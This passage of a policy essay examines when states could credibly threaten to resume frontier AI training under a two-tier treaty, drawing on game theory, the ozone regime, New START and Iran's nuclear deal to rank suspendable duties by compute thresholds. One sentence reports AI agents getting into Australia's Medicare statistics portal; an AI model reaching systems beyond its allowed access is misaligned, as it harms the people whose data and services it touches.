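However, the advantaged party need not be sure that the threat is sincere. Suppose it puts the risk of catastrophe at 2%, so that it would lose 20 on average from a resumption. Giving up 2 to prevent one is then worthwhile if it sees more than a 10% chance that the threat is sincere. The more dangerous the activity, the lower this threshold. This is the main weakness of the argument that such threats must fail, because few governments could be 90% certain of another's private views about AI. But the advantaged party will sometimes mistake a sincere threat for a bluff and refuse to give in, and the other government will then resume the activity.

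### Why the threat was easier to believe for ozone

A state that suspended its CFC limits bore only part of the harm it caused. Suppose an extra year's production did harm worth 1 to the producing country and 12 to the donors. With g and c unchanged, the country would gain 4 by resuming production, and the donors would lose 12 to save 2.

The real shares were probably uneven in that direction, because the tropics lost less ozone and because skin cancer is much more common among light-skinned people, who made up most of the population of the donor countries. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the late 1980s that cutting CFCs would bring the United States benefits worth many times the cost, even if no other country cut them. India's 1994 threat to leave the treaty was therefore believable as far as the ozone layer was concerned, though India would have lost trade by leaving.

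In *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (2000), the economist Scott Barrett argues that the Multilateral Fund's payments moved the problem of cooperation without removing it. Once poorer countries had agreed to cut ozone-depleting chemicals in return for money, the difficulty was getting richer countries to pay.

A state that resumed frontier AI training could not count on donors bearing most of the harm from a loss of control.

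### Threats that leave something to chance

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about nuclear strategy, distinguished between threats that are persuasive in themselves, threats that have to be made persuasive, and threats that are bound to look like bluffs. When Churchill said the British would fight on the beaches, nobody thought the decision depended on a new calculation of the costs. Declaring war over Poland, however, was a policy choice that the government could have made differently. Resuming AI training because money is late would also be a policy choice.

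Schelling (1980) described a way round the difficulty in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, and called it "the threat that leaves something to chance". If one of two people in a rowing boat threatens to capsize it unless the other rows, the other will not believe him, since both would drown. But he can start rocking the boat. Each rock adds a small chance of capsizing that he does not fully control, so he never has to decide to drown, and the other may start rowing before the boat capsizes.

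A state could do the same with frontier AI development. Suppose three years of development carried a 5% chance of catastrophe. The expected loss would be 50, ten times the gain, so a threat to resume for three years would be a bluff. Resuming for one month would carry a chance of about 0.14%, with an expected loss of 1.4 and a gain of only 0.14. This would be worthwhile only if it were likely enough to make the advantaged party pay. If the payment were worth 2, the disadvantaged party would need to believe that the chance of receiving it was nearly two in three.

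The advantaged party would lose 1.4 over the same month, which is less than the 2 it is trying to save, so it might wait. If it expected the suspension to last two months, it would lose less by paying. The outcome then depends on which government is more willing to let the risk build up, and that favours whichever is more reckless or better at seeming so.

Such a threat creates a real risk even when it succeeds. If ten disputes each ended with a payment after two months, the combined chance of catastrophe would be about 2.8%. States that had paid in full, and states that had never joined the treaty, would have faced the same risk.

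Schelling was thinking of nuclear crises, in which leaders had some idea of what was raising the danger and still misjudged it. In October 1962 American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to make a Soviet submarine surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts its captain came close to firing the torpedo. Governments in a dispute over AI would know less. A finance ministry abroad may not know that a training run is under way, let alone how dangerous it is, so it would have little reason to give in, even though the risk was real.

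### Punishments that hurt the punisher

Barrett's general explanation for weak environmental treaties is that states usually punish a cheat by doing less for the common good, which harms the punishers too. He writes that states can easily threaten a huge punishment but have difficulty making the threat credible.

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, worked out formally when such a threat can be believed. For illustration, suppose that cutting pollution costs a country 10 and brings every country, itself included, a benefit of 1. If one country cheats, the others stop cutting until it has cut alone for a time. With eleven countries, universal cuts are worth 11 − 10 = 1 to each. Each punishing country also gets 1, from the cheat's lone cut, so it loses nothing by punishing. With twenty countries, universal cuts are worth 10 to each, but punishing is still worth only 1.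 The others would rather forgive the cheat and resume universal cuts, and a country considering cheating can foresee this.

Many models of repeated dealings between states leave this out because they do not let the parties renegotiate after somebody has cheated, as diplomats always can. When Barrett allows for renegotiation, threats to abandon a common good are credible only if few countries are involved or if each has little to gain from cooperating. He calls the result depressing because it means cooperation is often hardest to sustain where it would do the most good. In the simple model above, too, a larger L makes restraint more valuable and the threat to abandon it less believable.

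A disadvantaged party that suspends the treaty's restraints does so alone rather than with eighteen others, which limits the harm it does to itself. This was a real advantage with CFCs, but it is much smaller with frontier AI if a single state's training run could be enough to cause the catastrophe.

The ozone treaty's ban on trade with non-members did not have this drawback to the same degree. Barrett thinks the ban was credible mainly because members feared that production would otherwise move to countries outside the treaty, so imposing it served their own interests. When Russia threatened not to comply in the 1990s, the other parties signalled that they might restrict trade with it, and this worked. Similarly, Irwin (2008), in *Implications for climate-change policy of research on cooperation in social dilemmas*, a background paper for the World Bank, reports that research on smaller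 groups finds cooperation improves when people can punish cheats without withdrawing their own cooperation.

### Whether an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma

So far the question has been whether a state would resume a dangerous activity over money. Writers on AI races have mostly asked whether a state would resume because a rival had, and they disagree about which of two games describes the choice. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In a stag hunt, which some writers call a trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint as long as it expects the other to hold back. The stag hunt is named after hunters who catch the stag only if they all stay at their posts.

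The best-known early model is *Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a certain level of skill and chooses how many precautions to take, though precautions slow it down. Disaster is more likely if the winner took fewer precautions. Teams take fewer precautions when they would hate to see a rival win. Adding teams could make disaster more likely, and the modellers were surprised to find that giving teams better information about one another's skill could too.

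In that model a disaster costs a team no more than defeat by a bitter enemy. Anyone who accepts this will find it hard to see why a state should hold back. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, do not accept it as a description of states. They give the choice these illustrative payoffs, shown here for one of the two states:

| This state's choice | The other state holds back | The other state races |
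|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

If the other state holds back, this state should too, because mutual restraint gives it 10 and racing alone gives it 2. If the other state races, this state should race too. If racing alone gave it 12 instead of 2, racing would be the better choice whatever the other state did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

On the payoffs in the table, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that even very imperfect inspection could support a treaty. To argue that mutual restraint has high value, they start from an assumption made by people who want the United States to race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished, losing control of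 the system would be as dangerous as losing to an enemy, and the few people in charge of it could dominate their own country.

They also show how a state might race in spite of the danger. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back, which it considers equally bad. The United States will then build. In the simple model, g rises from 5 to 200, the value of avoiding a 20% chance of losing 1,000, while the expected loss from going ahead is 100. Fear of a rival can thus make a threat to resume believable at levels of risk where a grievance over money could not.

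*Against racing to AGI* (2025) backs cooperation on similar grounds, arguing that coordination would reduce both the dangers of a race and the chance that an opponent gains a decisive advantage, and might also lower the risk of war. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in their preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, treat both games as possible and examine what determines which one applies. In their model, two states each choose to pause or race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of researchers. They set the value of winning safely at 1 and let the loss from a catastrophe vary above that. Both states pause if the loss is large enough and race if it is small, especially when they are nearly level. In between,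 there is a region where the game is a stag hunt and the outcome depends on trust.

In a fourth case, the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe, and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. This case most resembles a two-tier treaty. The laggard's threat is believable, but only because the leader has stopped and the laggard thinks it can win. China might be in that position, but a state without chips or laboratories, the kind most likely to depend on promised money, would not be.

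### A race that firms could restart

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines whether a threat to race can hold a rival back. It models two firms that can each develop AI at any speed from zero to a maximum, and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady pace. While the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does.

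The result depends on the hazard, which the model represents as a single rate. In one example, safety advances at half the firms' maximum speed. If the hazard is below 0.5 per unit of the model's time, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not. Between 0.5 and 1, both are equilibria, and each firm would prefer that both held back. Above 1, a firm does better by slowing down for a while even if its rival never slows, so permanent racing by both is no longer an equilibrium.

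When risk is in the middle range and the hazard is capped, a threat can support restraint. Both firms keep pace with safety research, and if either breaks away, both race forever. The threat is credible because if one firm races forever, the other's best reply is to race too. At high risk the threat is no longer credible, but the firms can hold back without it.

A state that would restrain itself for its own safety cannot credibly threaten to resume the activity, so an advantaged party that knows this has no need to pay for its restraint. Such self-restraint is good for the world but weakens a disadvantaged party's bargaining position. The simple model gave the same result for any risk above 0.5%.

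Barrett's objection applies to the threat when risk is in the middle range, because after a breach both firms would still do better by agreeing to stop than by racing for ever, and nothing in practice prevents them from talking. Secrecy also weakens the threat. If a firm can develop a new model privately, restraint survives at middling risk only when the delay before its rival sees the model is short, though at high risk it can survive any delay.

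The players in Fudenberg and Koh's model are companies that care only about profit and make no payments to each other. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. The model does not include a government that resumes a suspended activity because a third country has broken a promise.

Under a conditional suspension, which threats are believable depends on which of the two games the states are playing. In a stag hunt, a threat to resume training if another party does so first is believable, because each state would then want to resume anyway. A threat to resume over a missed payment is not believable, because the others are still holding back and restraint is still each state's best option. In a prisoner's dilemma both threats are believable, but each state is also tempted to resume when nobody has broken any promise.

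### Games about approaching a catastrophe

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment on how people behave when a group can avoid a shared disaster only by giving something up. Students played in groups of six, and each started with €40. Over ten rounds, each player chose, without talking to the others, whether to put €0, €2 or €4 into a climate fund. If the group collected €120, everybody kept what they had left. If it fell short, each player risked losing the rest. The experimenters told players beforehand whether the chance of this was 90%, 50% or 10%.

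When the risk of loss was 90%, a player whose group gave €2 each a round would end with €20 for certain, while one whose group gave nothing could expect €4. Yet only half of the ten groups reached the target. At 50%, one group in ten did, and at 10%, none did. The failures at 10% make financial sense, since a player who gave nothing could expect €36. The failures at 90% are more troubling, because every member of those groups had reason to avoid the disaster.

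In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett (2013) thinks the players failed almost certainly because they could not communicate, let alone make a treaty. He imagines the six agreeing to pay €20 each. If one pulls out, the other five can cut their combined contributions to €84 without abandoning the target. The sixth must then choose between paying the missing €36 and facing a 90% chance of losing everything. Either way, the sixth can expect to keep only €4, and so does better to stay in. The five keep €23.20 each, so this punishment costs them nothing. When countries know where the danger lies and the loss is large enough, Barrett writes, "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe".

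His method works because contributions add up, so the others can leave the last part of the burden to the state that pulled out. But under a limit on AI training, other states' extra restraint cannot make up for one state's dangerous training run.

The method also depends on knowing where the threshold is. In an experiment published in 2012, Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg had groups of ten contribute chips to avoid a loss of €15 each. The players could propose targets and make pledges. Groups that knew they needed 150 chips usually avoided the loss, but cooperation collapsed in groups that knew only that the number was between 100 and 200. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference.

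The reason is what a player gains or loses by holding back one chip. The more expensive chips cost a player €1 each, and every chip in the fund returned 5 cents to each member, so holding one back saved 95 cents. When a group is exactly at a known target, holding back one chip causes the full loss of €15. If the target may lie anywhere in a range of 100 chips, holding one back raises the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, an expected cost of 15 cents. Holding back therefore becomes profitable when the range is wider than about 16 chips. A later experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), confirmed that such a dividing line exists and that behaviour changes sharply around it.

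The danger from AI resembles the version of these experiments with an uncertain threshold. Nobody knows how capable AI must become before people lose control of it, so a government can tell itself that one more training run is probably safe. This uncertainty makes a threat to resume easier to believe, but it also makes resuming dangerous. A compute threshold gives states a definite number to agree on, but they know that drafters chose it and that crossing it slightly may do no harm. An uncertain threshold may still be better than none. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews these experiments and reports that groups facing an uncertain threshold cooperated more than groups facing none.

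*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeated Milinski's game at 90% risk but gave some players as little as €20 and others as much as €60. The poorer players gave up a larger share of their money than the richer ones. The players could not bargain, so the result does not show what they would have done with a right to suspend, but it fits the prediction that a weaker party, such as a poorer state, will keep restraining itself when the danger is great.

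### What students cannot show about states

Milinski was cautious about the comparison, according to the news agency IPS. His groups were small, the students understood the problem and the rules were simple, whereas larger groups cooperate less and climate negotiations are far more complicated. Other differences should make cooperation easier for governments, which can talk, sign treaties, send inspectors and take years to decide. But the students knew the probability of disaster, which no government knows for AI.

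These games do not test threats either, because players only decided how much to give and could not threaten to bring on the disaster unless somebody paid them. The ultimatum game comes closer. One player proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. Since the early 1980s experimenters have found that many people reject offers below about a fifth of the total. They carry out a self-harming threat because they feel cheated, and a government might feel the same if its donors had broken their word.

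But the stakes in most of these experiments were small. In 2011 Steffen Andersen and colleagues reported an ultimatum game in villages in north-east India, in which the largest sum was worth about 1,600 hours' wages. Players rejected low offers less often as the sum rose, and almost never at the largest sum. This suggests that anger makes self-harming threats believable mainly when the harm is small. The result is weak evidence about governments, because the villagers were deciding about their own money, whereas a leader who suspends a treaty immediately gets credit for standing up to the donors and may have left office before anyone knows whether the decision was safe.

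## Suspending only the low-risk restrictions, in steps

Graduated suspension takes frontier AI training out of a dispute over late payments but leaves the disadvantaged party something to withhold.

### From notice to return

Drafters would list every duty that the treaty places on the disadvantaged party, down to membership fees and annual reports. They would rank the duties by how much danger suspending each one would add, and group them into a few steps. If the default continued, the disadvantaged party could suspend the duties in the first step, then those in the next, but never those in the unconditional core.

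The ranking is difficult because the danger of suspending one duty depends on which others are still in force. If a government stops reporting how many AI chips it owns, inspectors can still count them. If it shuts out the inspectors, foreign intelligence agencies can still compare its reports with satellite pictures. If it does both, outsiders can only guess how many chips it has. Drafters would therefore have to judge each step as if the government had already taken all the earlier ones.

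Suppose a payment falls due on 1 January and does not arrive. In February the recipient sends the treaty's secretariat a notice that names the missing sum and the duties it proposes to suspend. The donor then has, say, 90 days to pay or show that it has already paid. If it does neither, the recipient takes the first step of the suspension in May. Every six months a panel checks whether the money is still missing and whether suspending those duties is still safe. The recipient may go further only if both are true. Once the treaty's treasurer confirms that the money has arrived, the recipient must resume all its duties within 30 days, without a vote or a new negotiation.

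Other agreements and proposals set very different periods. Parties to the Montreal Protocol consider a notice at their next annual meeting. In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a party accused of non-compliance has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. Those deadlines suit a suspected training run, but they may be too short for a missed payment, because a finance ministry may need a vote in parliament to find the money. Finke recommends four months' notice for a state that wants to withdraw from a compute limit. He reasons that an outsider could build a frontier data centre in about that time, so members who had to wait longer might fall behind. This reasoning does not apply to low-risk duties, because no state needs to suspend them quickly.

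The automatic return of the suspended restrictions works only if an outsider can certify that the default is over. A treasurer can confirm that a payment has arrived, but the two governments could argue for years about whether a promise to "cooperate on technology" had been kept.

### Five tests for a suspendable duty

A duty is fit for suspension if the answer to all of these questions is yes:

1. Can the state undo the effects by resuming the duty?
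2. Does the suspension add little danger?
3. Can inspectors still see whether the state is keeping its other duties?
4. Does the suspending state gain something?
5. Does the defaulting party lose something?

The test of reversibility is stricter than the law on countermeasures, which, read literally, requires only that the state be able to start performing again. The list treats danger and inspection separately because suspending a duty can be harmless in itself but remove the only means of detecting a breach of a more important one. The suspension should also benefit the suspending state, which would otherwise be depriving itself to make a point, and impose a loss on the defaulter to give it a reason to pay.

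The tests conflict. An advantaged party that fears dangerous AI joins the treaty for protection, so the duties it would miss most are usually the ones nobody should suspend.

### The compute thresholds

The draft that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 contains the most detailed set of AI duties available for trying out these tests.

The draft lets anyone train a model with fewer than 10²² FLOP without permission. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer's government must report the run before it begins and hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the total calculations. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list, and both American and Chinese inspectors must be at the site and approve the run in writing. The draft bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP.

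A lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and published the weights of many. The lower ceiling would limit how far anyone could improve those models.

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that these would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. They reason that few people would spend two years on an illegal run, so their draft lets anyone keep up to sixteen outside monitored buildings. A data centre with 10,000 such chips would reach 10²⁴ in a little over a day, and one with 100,000 in less than three hours.

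Scher and colleagues call their figures best guesses. Nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, so they set the ceiling slightly below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, the base model for DeepSeek-R1.

### Applying the tests to AI duties

The safest duties to suspend are fees and minor reporting duties, meaning annual statements on national AI policy or contributions to joint studies. The chip register is not a minor duty, since the draft requires states to update it every 90 days and inspectors rely on it. A state that stops paying or reporting can later settle its arrears and file its reports. But the defaulter would hardly notice the suspension, and under the draft the United States and China would at first pay for the organisation themselves, so a poor state would have no fee to withhold.

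A government would gain more by suspending limits on the use of existing models. The draft treaty mostly lets people keep running them on monitored chips, but another treaty might require human supervision of AI agents or cap the computing power a country devotes to them. A government that suspended such limits could let its companies sell more services, and it could switch the agents off later. The harm would mostly be incremental, though not always small, as Australia found when OpenAI's agents got into its Medicare statistics portal.

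Any limit on using existing models for AI research would have to go into the unconditional core rather than this step. In August 2025, running existing models seemed fairly safe to Scher and colleagues because it was not obvious that the models could contribute substantially to building superintelligence. METR's study of Anthropic has since made that doubtful.

Monitored training, between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, requires developers to obtain approval and to let inspectors watch, and drafters could separate these duties. A state could suspend the approval requirement but keep the inspections. Its universities and companies could then train medium-sized models without asking Washington and Beijing, while inspectors on site checked that they used only approved techniques. The defaulting state would lose its veto, which it might value. Models trained with about 10²² FLOP have so far seemed harmless,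 but those near 10²⁴ come close to recent frontier models. It would be safer to suspend the approval requirement only up to 10²³ FLOP, and only for new models, because the same amount of computation could achieve much more if used to train a powerful published model further. Even then, the effects would be only partly reversible, since the state would keep the models and the experience.

Suspending the restriction on training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be valuable to the suspending state and alarming to the defaulter, but it fails the tests of reversibility and danger.

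A government with 10,000 chips and no inspectors could finish a prohibited training run before the other members agreed on a formal protest. The risk of suspending chip inspections is easy to underestimate because turning an inspector away causes no immediate harm.

The draft has no article on protecting model weights from theft. A state that relaxed this protection would save a little money and risk a theft that later compliance could not undo.

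| Duty, from least to most dangerous to suspend | Reversible? | Little added danger? | Can inspectors still see? | Gain to suspending state | Cost to defaulter | Place in the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fees and reporting extras | Yes | Yes | Yes | Small | Very small | First step |
| Limits on using existing models, except for AI research | Mostly | Usually | Yes | Moderate | Moderate | Second step |
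| Approval of new training runs from 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Partly | Probably, for now | Yes, if monitoring continues | Moderate, if the state has chips | Moderate | Third step |
| Approval of training runs from 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Partly | Doubtful | Yes, if monitoring continues | Moderate | Moderate | Core |
| Inspection of chips | Not for the period missed | No | No | Small | Large | Core |
| Security of model weights | No | No | Yes | Small | Large | Core |
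| Ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP | No | No | Yes | Large | Large | Core |

The order of the last three rows is debatable, but it has no practical effect because no party could suspend any of them.

### New START: the limits stayed and the inspectors left

Russia did roughly the reverse of this in 2023, when it suspended the inspections under New START and said it would keep the limits.

The New START treaty, signed in 2010, allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each could inspect the other up to 18 times a year. They exchanged databases of their forces twice a year and notified each other when they moved weapons. By February 2023 they had made 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty*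 (2023), a note from the American Society of International Law.

The United States and Russia agreed to stop inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 the United States announced that it wanted to resume them. Russia responded by exempting all its sites from inspection, saying that American visa and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out. The State Department answered that the exemption clause was for particular problems at particular sites, and that nothing prevented Russian inspectors from coming. In November Russia called off a meeting of the commission that handled disputes under the treaty.

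On 21 February 2023 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending New START. His foreign ministry alleged a material breach by the United States and a fundamental change of circumstances, saying that Washington was trying to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia over Ukraine. The ministry promised to respect the treaty's numerical limits until it expired and to keep announcing missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. It called the suspension reversible, but according to Meduza (2023), a Russian news outlet based abroad, the conditions for reversing it were "a show of political will" in Washington and a good-faith effort to reduce tension, neither of which an official could have certified. PISM's *Russia Suspends the New START Treaty* (2023), an analysis from a Polish foreign-policy institute, interpreted the move as an attempt to force concessions over Ukraine by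 threatening an arms race that Russia was too poor to win.

The United States called the suspension invalid and replied in kind. In March it stopped sending Russia its twice-yearly data. From 1 June it also withheld most notifications, cancelled Russian inspectors' visas and stopped supplying data from missile tests, while still observing the limits. The US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) emphasised that these countermeasures were proportionate and reversible and that Washington would end them if Russia complied. The measures did not change Russia's position. The Arms Control Association's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal* reported a State Department official as saying that Moscow had refused to change course in talks the week before. Within four months of Putin's speech, the two governments had shut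 down most of the treaty's verification.

The limits themselves held fairly well. In mid-2023 the State Department found no significant Russian activity above them. For 2024 it was still confident that Russia had not breached them on a large scale. But it thought Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*. Russia's last declaration, in September 2022, listed 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. Satellite images can be used to count missile silos and submarines, but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of arms-control specialists, had expected confidence in the warhead limit in particular to fall over time.

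Neither side restored verification before the treaty ended on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered the previous September to keep observing the limits informally for a year. President Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament on 11 February that Russia would stay within the limits only as long as the United States did. This unilateral statement replaced a binding limit with inspectors, and nobody could properly check it. A State Department official said later that month that he knew of no informal understanding.

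This history gives some support to graduated suspension, because two hostile governments largely kept to a limit on their arsenals for three years after they stopped checking on each other. An AI treaty might not give governments the same reasons to comply. A few dozen extra warheads would not have changed the balance between two such large arsenals, so each side could tolerate some uncertainty. Under a ban on dangerous training, a single undetected run might be enough to cause the harm the ban is meant to prevent.

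Monitoring AI poses a difficulty much like that of counting warheads. Scher and colleagues expect satellites and electricity records to reveal data centres with more than about 10,000 chips, but it is hard to tell from outside whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one. If a state shut out inspectors, other governments might know where its chips were but not whether it was keeping the ban.

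The American reply also shows why verification would have to be in the treaty's unconditional core for every party. If the treaty barred only the disadvantaged party from suspending inspections, the advantaged party could withhold its own data in return.

### Iran's steps away from the 2015 nuclear deal

Iran came closer to conditional suspension than Russia, because it withdrew its restraint gradually while waiting for benefits others had promised. In July 2015 it agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The agreement was a set of political commitments rather than a treaty.

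Iran's main limits were on enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Iran promised not to enrich above 3.67%, to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched material, and to use about 5,000 centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, all of the old IR-1 type. It also promised not to enrich at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain.

In paragraph 26 of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, Iran stated that it would treat renewed American sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part". Paragraph 36 let any participant do the same if a commission and then foreign ministers failed to settle its complaint, a process that would take about five weeks. Neither paragraph ranked the commitments or limited how far a state could go in suspending them.

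President Trump left the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran kept to its limits for another year while European governments tried to preserve some trade. On 8 May 2019, Iran cited both paragraphs and announced that it would start to reduce its commitments. It gave the remaining participants 60 days to protect its oil sales and banking, and took further steps at similar intervals.

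| Date | What Iran did |
|---|---|
| May 2019 | Stopped observing the limit on its stockpile, which it exceeded in July |
| July 2019 | Enriched above 3.67%, to about 4.5% |
| September 2019 | Dropped the limits on developing newer centrifuges |
| November 2019 | Resumed enrichment at Fordow |
| January 2020 | Dropped the limit on the number of centrifuges |
| January 2021 | Enriched to 20% |
| February 2021 | Ended the extra inspections it had accepted in 2015 |
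| April 2021 | Enriched to 60% |

Iran's early steps followed much of the logic of graduated suspension. It began with the stockpile, which it could reduce again by sending material abroad, as it had when it shipped about 11 tonnes to Russia in December 2015. Through all five steps, up to January 2020, it let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) stay, and they confirmed what it was doing. It repeatedly said it would reverse course if it received the promised benefits.

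Iran gained very little from this restraint. France proposed a $15 billion credit line, which needed American consent and never materialised. A European payment channel set up to avoid the sanctions completed its first transaction, for medical goods, in March 2020. The European governments also rejected Iran's argument that the agreement entitled it to reduce its commitments.

Iran then took more dangerous steps. After gunmen killed one of its leading nuclear scientists in November 2020, its parliament passed a law requiring enrichment to 20% and an end to the extra inspections unless sanctions relief came. The move to 60% followed an explosion at the Natanz enrichment plant, which Iran blamed on Israel. By then Iran was responding to attacks as well as to broken promises, and a schedule of steps written for late payments would not have covered attacks.

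Iran was closer to weapons-grade uranium than its enrichment percentages suggested, because most of the work is done at low levels. Enriching uranium to 3.67% takes roughly 70% of the work needed to reach the 90% suitable for weapons. Reaching 20% takes about 90% of the work, and reaching 60% about 99%. By 13 June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. The IAEA counts about 42 kilograms as enough for one bomb if enriched further, so Iran had enough for ten. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day, and the United States joined in nine days later. Enrichment endangered Iran because of how other governments reacted, whereas a loss of control over AI would itself endanger the state that caused it.

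Iran could still have diluted its uranium and dismantled its centrifuges, but its engineers would have kept what they learned from building and running newer machines. The IR-6 centrifuge, which Iran was using in quantity by 2022, enriches several times as fast as the IR-1. When negotiators tried to revive the agreement in 2021 and 2022, American officials concluded that the 2015 limits would no longer keep Iran a year away from having enough material for a bomb, as intended. The negotiators also disagreed about who should move first, and Iran wanted a guarantee that a later American president would not leave the agreement again.

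The record of the missing years was also lost. After February 2021, cameras continued filming in Iran's centrifuge workshops, but Iran kept the recordings, and it removed the cameras in June 2022. The IAEA later reported that it could not reconstruct how many centrifuges Iran had made, so even a fully cooperative Iran would have had trouble proving it had declared them all. Similarly, a state that returned to an AI treaty after a year without chip inspections might be unable to prove that it had trained nothing prohibited.

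### When the safe step becomes dangerous

A fixed set of steps can also become more dangerous over time, even if no state takes a new one. Scher and colleagues cite research that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10²³ FLOP would achieve after two years what 9 × 10²³ achieves today, and a run of 10²² would match today's 10²⁴ after about 4.2 years. To keep the third step equally safe, drafters would have to cut its ceiling from 10²³ to about 1.1 × 10²² after two years, leaving almost nothing to suspend.

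Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the calculations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Iran's newer centrifuges had a similar effect, because a limit on the number of machines restricts enrichment less when each machine does more work.

The draft's limits on research should slow this progress. But a state could weaken those limits by doing unsupervised medium-sized training runs, which are good for testing new methods. That is a strong reason to keep inspectors in the building and the list of approved techniques in force when a state suspends the approval requirement.

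Someone must also be able to move a duty into the core as the danger grows. In the draft, the head of the technical body can change the compute thresholds at once for thirty days, but the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, must approve the change after that. Those two states would probably be the advantaged parties in a two-tier treaty. In a dispute over money, the state that owed the money would then be reducing what the recipient could suspend. Drafters could give the decision to a panel that neither side controls. They could also require the treaty to replace each duty moved into the core with something of similar value to the recipient, but a safe replacement would be harder to find with each year of progress.

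### How much pressure the safe steps apply

The duties that pass the safety tests most easily are also the ones the defaulter can most easily do without. In the invented units of the earlier model of threats, the defaulter, which is the advantaged party, loses 2 by keeping its promise. Suppose it loses 0.1 when a recipient suspends fees and extra reporting, 0.5 when the recipient suspends limits on using existing models, and 0.4 when the recipient stops asking for approval of medium-sized training runs. These losses total 1.0, so the defaulter would rather accept every permitted step than keep its promise.

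If three recipients acted together, the donor would lose 3.0 and would do better to pay. The ozone talks suggest that a group has more influence, since the Multilateral Fund grew while several developing countries were linking their cuts to its payments. A treaty could let recipients with the same unpaid claim take a step together. But each additional state would add some danger, especially if several were training models without approval at once, and a donor might divide the group by paying only its largest member.

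The two precedents are discouraging. The American countermeasures of 2023 were reversible and not very dangerous, and Russia ignored them. Iran's first five steps brought an offer of credit and one shipment of medicine. Indirect talks with Washington began only in April 2021, after Iran had started enriching uranium to 20%. But a new American president who wanted to revive the agreement had also taken office by then, so it is unclear how much the more dangerous step contributed.

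A government that has taken every permitted step and still hasn't been paid must either accept the loss or suspend the core restrictions too. Accepting the loss is harder because its officials have spent a year or more telling the public that suspension would bring the money. Iran had no core to stop at. A written core would at least make the next step an open breach, which other members could treat as one, but it would not give the recipient another way to get paid. To provide one without adding danger, the treaty would need duties that the recipient could suspend without affecting safety and that are expensive for the defaulter to lose, such as paying royalties on its companies' patents.

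## Remedies that leave the restriction in force: damages, deposits and withheld benefits

A recipient that has no more duties it can safely suspend still has a claim to what the other side promised. It can pursue that claim through a substitute remedy while the limit on the dangerous activity stays in force. It might win damages, draw on a deposit the advantaged party made in advance, or withhold a benefit that matters only to the advantaged party.

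Proposals that states pay damages instead of suspending a restraint can mean either of two kinds of compensation. An advantaged party that fails to deliver money or access owes the recipient for the shortfall. A state that causes a catastrophe would owe everyone it harmed, and that state might be the recipient itself, if it had resumed a training run. Only compensation for non-delivery can replace suspension, because it gives the recipient what suspension was meant to obtain.

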